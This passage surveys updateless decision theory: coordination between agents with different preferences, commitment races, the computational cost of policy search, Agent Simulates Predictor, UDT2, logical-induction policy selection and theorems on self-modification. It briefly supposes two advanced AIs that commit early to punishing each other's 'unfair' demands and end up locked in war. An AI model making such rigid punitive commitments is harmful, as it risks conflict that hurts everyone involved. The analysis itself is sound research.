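If the players want different things, there may be no mapping that is best for all of them. Slepnev thought his argument could be extended to games like the stag hunt, where a group of players can together get each member's best possible result. He left out the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player's favourite outcome is the other's worst. Choosing well among equilibria doesn't help there either, because mutual defection is the only equilibrium when the players' choices are independent.

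In 2010, Dai wrote that he had hoped agents with different preferences could reach a good and fair outcome if each pursued its own preferences and took logical correlations into account. Those correlations weren't enough even for an agent and its copy, so he suspected that the problem of coordinating agents with different preferences might have no solution. He suggested working from the top down instead, by specifying a fair way to merge the agents' preferences and finding out how to get them to join.

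Demski, in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), argued that the feature that lets UDT coordinate with itself hinders it when it deals with other agents. UDT chooses its policy before observing anything. This is an advantage against an opponent that observes and adapts. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses, but both do far worse if neither swerves. If one driver has committed to going straight and the other knows it, the other does best to swerve.

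Two UDT agents in effect choose their strategies at the same time, without seeing each other's. An agent can coordinate with itself because all of its instances start from the same prior, but two separate agents have no reason to share one. Demski thought that agents probably have to learn which equilibrium they are in, for example by playing repeatedly. But repeated play allows very many equilibria, some terrible for everyone. A more hopeful commenter under *Anyone want to debate publicly about FDT?* reported early work on agents that use infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning with sets of probability distributions. In repeated games, these agents seem to converge on outcomes that are nearly efficient and give each player more than it could guarantee by itself. The commenter still considered multi-agent problems open in general.

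Being able to predict one's opponent can even be a handicap. In the comments on Demski's post, one reader defended a version of UDT that searches for proofs about how its own action affects its payoff. Another asked whether he would swerve in a game of chicken against this program if it had enough computing power to simulate him. The questioner wouldn't, because the program would predict this and find that its own best move was to swerve. The defender agreed that he would also win this way.

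An agent therefore has a reason to commit before it learns what its opponent will do. Demski wrote that if both agents reason like this, they end up in "a race to make the most uninformed decision". They also have less time to choose an entire policy, which is harder than choosing one action.

Daniel Kokotajlo, in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), explored where such races could lead. In his sense, an agent is first if it makes its commitment before learning of the other's, largely regardless of timing. Becoming updateless is like making a great many commitments at once. His example is a pair of advanced AIs that each resolve, after a little thought, to punish anyone who makes unfair demands. One AI considers a demand unfair if it exceeds the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each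 side the same fraction of the most it could have got.

These standards can conflict even if both sides are sincere. Suppose A and B can each gain up to 100 points. B can have 100 as long as A takes no more than 50, and loses two points for each point A takes beyond that. The Nash solution gives A 50 and B 100. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each about 67. If A is committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, each regards the other's demand as attempted extortion and punishes it. Kokotajlo imagines the two AIs meeting years later, locked into a war.

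Kokotajlo argued that foreseeing this problem would not necessarily make intelligent agents think longer before committing. They would all be better off if everyone did so, but each can still gain by committing sooner. He was not certain the problem was serious. In later discussions, he suggested that an agent could keep studying bargaining while putting off detailed thought about what hostile agents might commit to. It could also adopt a firm rule against letting others exploit it. Another participant replied that its opponents might adopt equally firm rules against compromise, for the same reasons.

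Slepnev's more basic reply to Demski was that there is no best player of multiplayer games, because how well a player does depends on who the others are. Another commenter pointed out that this follows whenever a game has several equilibria and different opponents aim for different ones. Demski agreed, but he wasn't asking for a strategy that beats everyone. Even a single agent has no strategy that is best in every environment, but it can have one that is best given its uncertainty about which environment it is in. Demski wanted an equally satisfying account of what to do when the uncertainty is about other agents who are trying to predict you, and he thought UDT didn't provide one.

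## Can an agent with limited time and computing power use UDT1.1?

UDT1.1 requires an agent to compare every mapping it could implement. The two-copies game has only four mappings, but in a game with several steps the number soon becomes too large for any computer to compare. *UDT1.01* is the first in a series of posts from 2024 about adapting UDT to agents with limited computing power.

### The size of the search

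Suppose a game lasts n steps, with two possible actions and two possible observations at each step. The agent makes its first choice in one situation, its second in one of two, its third in one of four, and so on, which gives 2^n − 1 situations. A mapping assigns one of the two actions to each situation, so there are 2^(2^n − 1) mappings. The last column of the table assumes a computer that evaluates a billion mappings a second.

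| Steps | Situations | Mappings | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 128 | Far less than a second |
| 5 | 31 | About 2.1 billion | 2 seconds |
| 6 | 63 | About 9 × 10^18 | 290 years |
| 10 | 1,023 | About 9 × 10^307 | 3 × 10^291 years |

Each extra step squares the number of mappings and then doubles it, so faster hardware hardly helps. A computer a million times faster would finish the six-step game in under three hours but would need about 5 × 10^15 years for seven steps.

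Some problems have structure that allows a shortcut, but no shortcut works for all problems. For any mapping, there is an environment that rewards an agent for following exactly that mapping and punishes any departure, even in a single situation. All the other mappings get the same bad score, so you learn almost nothing about which mapping is good by trying one of them.

An agent whose prior already singled out the right mapping wouldn't have to search for it, but somebody would have had to put that knowledge in the prior. This is one of the series' main criticisms of UDT1.1. The rule relies on an enormous amount of information about how the environment responds to each mapping, though it can seem to need no data because it never updates. Decision problems include that information from the start, with no account of how an agent could have learned it.

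The agent might even have to compare infinitely many mappings. In the discussion of his note, McAllister pointed out that an agent can't put a limit on how much it will one day remember, so it can't put a limit on the length of its inputs. A finite description of the mappings would not tell the agent how to find the best one, and there might not be a best one. One reply was that UDT1.1 defines what makes a decision optimal and leaves open how to compute it. If someone asks you to name as large a number as you can, there is no best answer, but more resources let you give a better one. McAllister accepted this reading, though it means that UDT1.1 is more a standard for judging algorithms than an algorithm anyone could run.

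The series responds by ruling out most environments and focusing on those where changing an action in one situation has a fixed effect on the probability of each later observation, whatever the agent would do in other situations. By the series' formulas, describing a ten-step environment of this kind takes about 4 million numbers, compared with roughly 10^311 for an arbitrary one. The restriction also makes it possible to say how much an action in one situation influences what happens in another, for example because a predictor foresees it. If an agent is quite likely to reach a situation and its action there has little influence on anything else, it can concentrate on making that situation go well.

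The hope was that such an agent could go back to choosing one action at a time, as in UDT1. But the restriction is not quite enough, as a small example from the series shows. You can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster, which is worth 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared. The probability that it is prepared equals p, the probability that you fight. Your expected utility is

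0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²

which is highest at p = 1/4, where it equals 9/16. Whether fighting is a good idea therefore depends on how likely you were to fight.

The series describes an agent that improves its policy only gradually. The agent estimates its current policy, works out which action it would help to take slightly more often, and takes that action. In the monster game, it fights if it thinks its probability of fighting is below 1/4 and plays safe if it thinks the probability is higher. If its beliefs about itself are accurate, its estimate of that probability should settle near 1/4.

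This procedure can get stuck at a policy that is only locally optimal, such as pressing red both times in the button game. According to the series, this will probably matter less in large problems, where there are many directions in which to improve. Training neural networks by small improvements works well even though it isn't guaranteed to find the best network, which is some reason to expect decent policies from such an agent. But the agent is no longer guaranteed to find the best policy, which was the point of UDT1.1.

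### Agent Simulates Predictor

A limited agent also has to act before it has worked out everything that follows from what it knows. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) gives the example of a choice between two options, where the first is right if the 10^100th digit of π is 1 and the second is right otherwise. Standard decision theory recommends calculating the digit, which doesn't help an agent that can't. Uncertainty about facts that one could in principle derive is called logical uncertainty. UDT leaves it for the mathematical intuition M to handle.

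More computing power can make an agent do worse. Gary Drescher, who contributed to a private mailing list on decision theory, proposed a problem in April 2010 that shows this, called Agent Simulates Predictor. Slepnev published it with Drescher's permission in *Example decision theory problem* (2011).

The problem uses the same amounts of money as the transparent Newcomb problem, but the box that may hold $1,000,000 is closed. The predictor fills it only if it expects the agent to leave behind the other box, which holds $1,000. The predictor can't simulate the agent in detail, but it understands the agent's decision theory and knows how much computing power the agent has. The agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor completely.

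The agent runs the simulation and learns what the predictor did. From then on, M gives that prediction a probability of 1 whatever the agent supposes about its own choice. Taking both boxes now looks better by $1,000, so the agent takes both. But the predictor can work out that the agent will do this, so it leaves the closed box empty. The agent gets $1,000, while an agent that always took one box without simulating anything would have got $1,000,000.

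Choosing a mapping doesn't help, because the agent has only one input and its mappings correspond to its two actions. Under UDT1.1, the agent sets aside what it has observed but not what it has computed. If M has already computed the prediction, that prediction is the same for every mapping. The agent has in effect updated on a mathematical fact, with the same bad result as updating on the coin in counterfactual mugging.

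Some readers of Slepnev's post thought the problem was unfair or badly posed. One argued that a predictor should be allowed to respond only to an agent's strategy, meaning what the agent does on each observation, and not to the decision theory that produced it. Dai had already argued on the mailing list that one can't always describe an environment as a function of the agent's strategy. He gave two examples on 12 April 2010 and later reposted them in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"* (2019).

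In one problem, Omega simulates you for 10^100 steps of computation and predicts that you will one-box only if the simulation decides to do so within those steps. You have 10^200 steps to decide. In the other problem, Omega shows you a million boxes and puts $1 million in each one except the box it predicts you will choose. It used 10^100 steps to make the prediction, taking whatever shortcuts it could find, and you have 10^50 more steps than it used.

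The first game rewards you for deciding quickly, and the second for deciding in a way that Omega can't predict. Neither property appears in an input-output mapping. Two programs can implement the same mapping but earn different amounts because one is slower, so an agent that compares only mappings ignores something that affects its payoff.

### UDT2

Dai proposed a remedy, UDT2, in a message to the mailing list on 25 January 2011. He started from a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between two agents, A and B. Both know that A must decide within 10^100 steps and that B has vastly longer. While B works out the consequences of its options, it is likely to simulate A and discover A's move. It then treats that move as fixed and defects.

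Dai thought A should turn itself into a program K, which simulates the original A and B and cooperates only if both turn themselves into K within a certain time. If B discovers that A has done this, B can also work out that A will defect unless B becomes K before the deadline. Knowing A's decision then no longer gives B a reason to defect, so both become K and cooperate.

To get an agent that would find such a solution by itself, Dai made two changes to UDT1. The agent chooses among programs that it could become, and it takes into account the consequences of how long it spends choosing. He sketched the following procedure:

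1. M runs continuously, refining its estimates.
2. At regular intervals the agent interrupts M and asks what would follow if S, on input X, became program T at the present time t. It asks this for every program T.
3. The agent becomes the T with the highest expected utility and returns T(X). One of the options is to let M run for another interval and ask again.

For the two-copies game, Dai suggested the program "return A if the input is 1, otherwise return B". Each copy would become this program if M estimated that this would make the other copy more likely to do the same, which Dai considered a reasonable assumption. The copies would then run the same program but give different outputs, as the game requires. Dai liked that UDT2 reaches this result without an instruction to ignore the input until the end.

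The drawback of UDT2 is that success depends on M again, as it did under UDT1. An agent using UDT2 supposes only that S becomes T on the input it received, and M has to estimate what S becomes on the other input. If M treated the two choices as independent, the copies could fail to reach the solution.

Dai also wrote that he thought UDT2 solved Agent Simulates Predictor and his own variants of Newcomb's problem, but he skipped the details. Presumably, before simulating the predictor, the agent would turn itself into a program that takes one box. The predictor could foresee this and fill the box.

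UDT2 requires the agent to stop thinking at the right moment but has no exact rule for when that is. Dai said it was not entirely clear how to formulate the theory more precisely, and M was no better specified than before. At each interruption, M has to estimate whether more thought is worth the time, using only the beliefs it has reached so far. If those beliefs are poor and M doesn't detect this, the agent may turn itself into a bad program almost at once. When Dai reposted the message in 2019, he wrote that he was "not very happy with it currently".

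### Choosing a policy with early beliefs

By then researchers had a more precise candidate for part of what M does. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. A logical inductor works like a market in which simple programs trade bets on such statements. The prices serve as probabilities and become more reliable the longer the market runs.

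Demski used this idea in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). His agent can run an inductor for n steps, but it chooses a policy at an earlier step, f(n), using the beliefs it has then. The policy is a program that takes the inductor's beliefs at step n and returns an action, so the agent decides early how to use what it will learn later. A policy can be as simple as "take the action that is best according to the later beliefs".

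Demski tried this on a counterfactual mugging in which a mathematical fact replaces the coin. Suppose Omega asks for the $10 if some distant digit of π is odd. At step f(n) the agent can't yet compute the digit and thinks odd and even equally likely, so a policy of paying has an expected value of $45, as with the coin. The agent keeps to this policy at step n, even if it has since learned that the digit is odd.

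Agent Simulates Predictor works in a similar way. If f(n) is small enough, the predictor can simulate the choice of policy and respond to it. The early inductor hasn't yet worked out the prediction, so it can calculate that a policy of taking one box leads to a full box. The later inductor may have worked out exactly what the predictor did, but the agent has already chosen its policy by then.

Choosing f is difficult because the agent has to wait until its beliefs are sensible, but it must choose a policy before it learns the fact that it would do better to ignore. If f grows more slowly, the method handles mathematical coins that are easier to compute, but the agent takes longer to arrive at reasonable policies and has to take wilder possibilities seriously. Demski had no principled way to choose f, and his results concern only what happens as n grows without limit. He called the method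 "just a dirty trick" that gives no insight, though he knew of no other trick that solved so many problems at once.

A related problem arises if the set of candidate policies grows too fast. The early inductor will then have inaccurate estimates for most of them, and the agent will tend to pick a policy whose value it has overestimated. Demski solved this by expanding the set slowly enough for the market to correct such errors, so this agent also searches only a small part of the space that UDT1.1 would search.

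Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, asked in the comments whether the agent could use an even earlier stage of the inductor to decide how to use the early one. Someone warned in reply that an agent may give up control to beings that don't exist if it ignores too much of what it has learned, and may miss chances to cooperate if it ignores too little.

Demski was also fairly sure that his method fails on a problem called Troll Bridge. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and it occasionally experiments to learn what its actions do. A troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses as an experiment, so crossing deliberately is safe. But Demski sketched a proof that the agent will eventually convince itself that crossing is dangerous, and will then cross only as an experiment. Choosing a slower f only delays this.

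In 2025, Demski and colleagues called a limited agent's prior, its early beliefs, "terrible". A logical inductor's first probabilities can be almost anything, so there is little reason to follow a plan based on them. The researchers would like the agent to act as if it had updated on its later thinking whenever that is an advantage.

Their model for this is a counterfactual mugging with a biased coin, where every bias is equally likely. Omega asks the agent for $10 if the coin lands heads and may pay it $100 if the coin lands tails. Before the deciding toss, the agent watches some practice tosses. If Omega's reward depends on what the agent would have done after seeing those same tosses, UDT1.1 uses them to estimate the bias and pays only if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over what the agent would have done after every possible set of practice tosses, UDT1.1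 pays regardless of what it saw. It uses the evidence exactly when Omega bases its prediction on that evidence. Nobody yet knows how to get the same behaviour for mathematical discoveries, partly because it isn't clear what should count as an observation when an agent learns something by thinking.

### Would a UDT agent change its own rule?

An agent that can rewrite its own code might replace its decision rule. The 2025 paper is mainly about when an agent would not want to do this. For UDT1.1, the answer is simple if the environment rewards only effective behaviour.

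A robot could rewire itself in the morning so that it will press a green button in the afternoon. It could get the same result by going through the motions of rewiring, without changing anything, and then pressing green anyway. Demski and colleagues call the second policy the effective version of the first. Their fairness assumption is that two policies with the same effective version have the same expected utility.

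Their theorem is that, under this assumption, UDT1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification. The proof is that every such policy has an effective version that contains no self-modification and, by the assumption, has the same expected utility. This effective version is also among the policies that UDT1.1 compares, so the agent can always get the best result without modifying its own code. It might still modify itself when policies tie for best.

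The assumption excludes environments that penalize an agent for how it thinks, such as one that penalizes programs written in a particular language. It arguably also excludes Dai's timed version of Newcomb's problem, because the payoff depends on how long the agent takes to decide.

Demski and colleagues found the theorem unsatisfying because it doesn't address the question of trust. UDT1.1 chooses every action in a single calculation, so no earlier self has to rely on the judgement of a later one. Real agents can't plan everything in advance, so they have to do new thinking when a situation arises. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had argued in 2013 that a good theorem should allow for this, so that an agent can trust its successor without being able to predict what it will do.

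For this reason Demski and colleagues returned to UDT1, which chooses each action while uncertain about the others. But UDT1 has the bug that UDT1.1 was meant to fix, and an agent that knew about the bug would want to rewrite itself as UDT1.1. They therefore had to assume that the bug never causes trouble.

Their first attempt assumes that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each action in that policy, judged separately, also looks at least as good to the agent as its own corresponding action. The red and green buttons are a counterexample. An agent that expects to press red both times would do better by pressing green both times, but a single press of green looks worse to it. Given this assumption and fairness, UDT1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. If it did, the effective version of its policy would be just as good overall and would contain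 an ordinary action in place of the self-modifying one. By assumption, the ordinary action would look at least as good, which is a contradiction. Demski and colleagues called the assumption "bold and unjustifiable", since it comes close to assuming that the agent trusts itself.

Another version of the theorem makes the agent reason about its own decision rule. It needs five assumptions:

- A self-modification changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation and can't trigger further modifications.
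- Modifying itself is worth the same to the agent as only appearing to do so, given that it would have made the changed response anyway.
- For any two observations, the agent's estimate of what it would get by choosing the best pair of actions is at least as high as the value of that pair, even if it doesn't know which pair is best.
- The agent is certain that the action that looks best for one observation by itself also belongs to the best pair.
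- The agent is certain that it follows UDT1, though it may not know which actions will result.

The proof compares a self-modification with the best pair of a present action and a later response. The modification amounts to an action now that looks the same from the outside and a forced response later, so it can't be worth more than the best pair. The agent expects at least that pair's value if it later gives the response the pair requires, and it is certain that UDT1 will choose that response without being forced. An ordinary action now is therefore at least as good as the modification.

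This agent can trust its later choices without knowing what they will be, but it has to know how good they will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found it. The proof also requires the agent to form expectations about its own expectations, which is hard to do consistently and harder with limited computing power. The fourth assumption still excludes the button example when the agent expects to press red.
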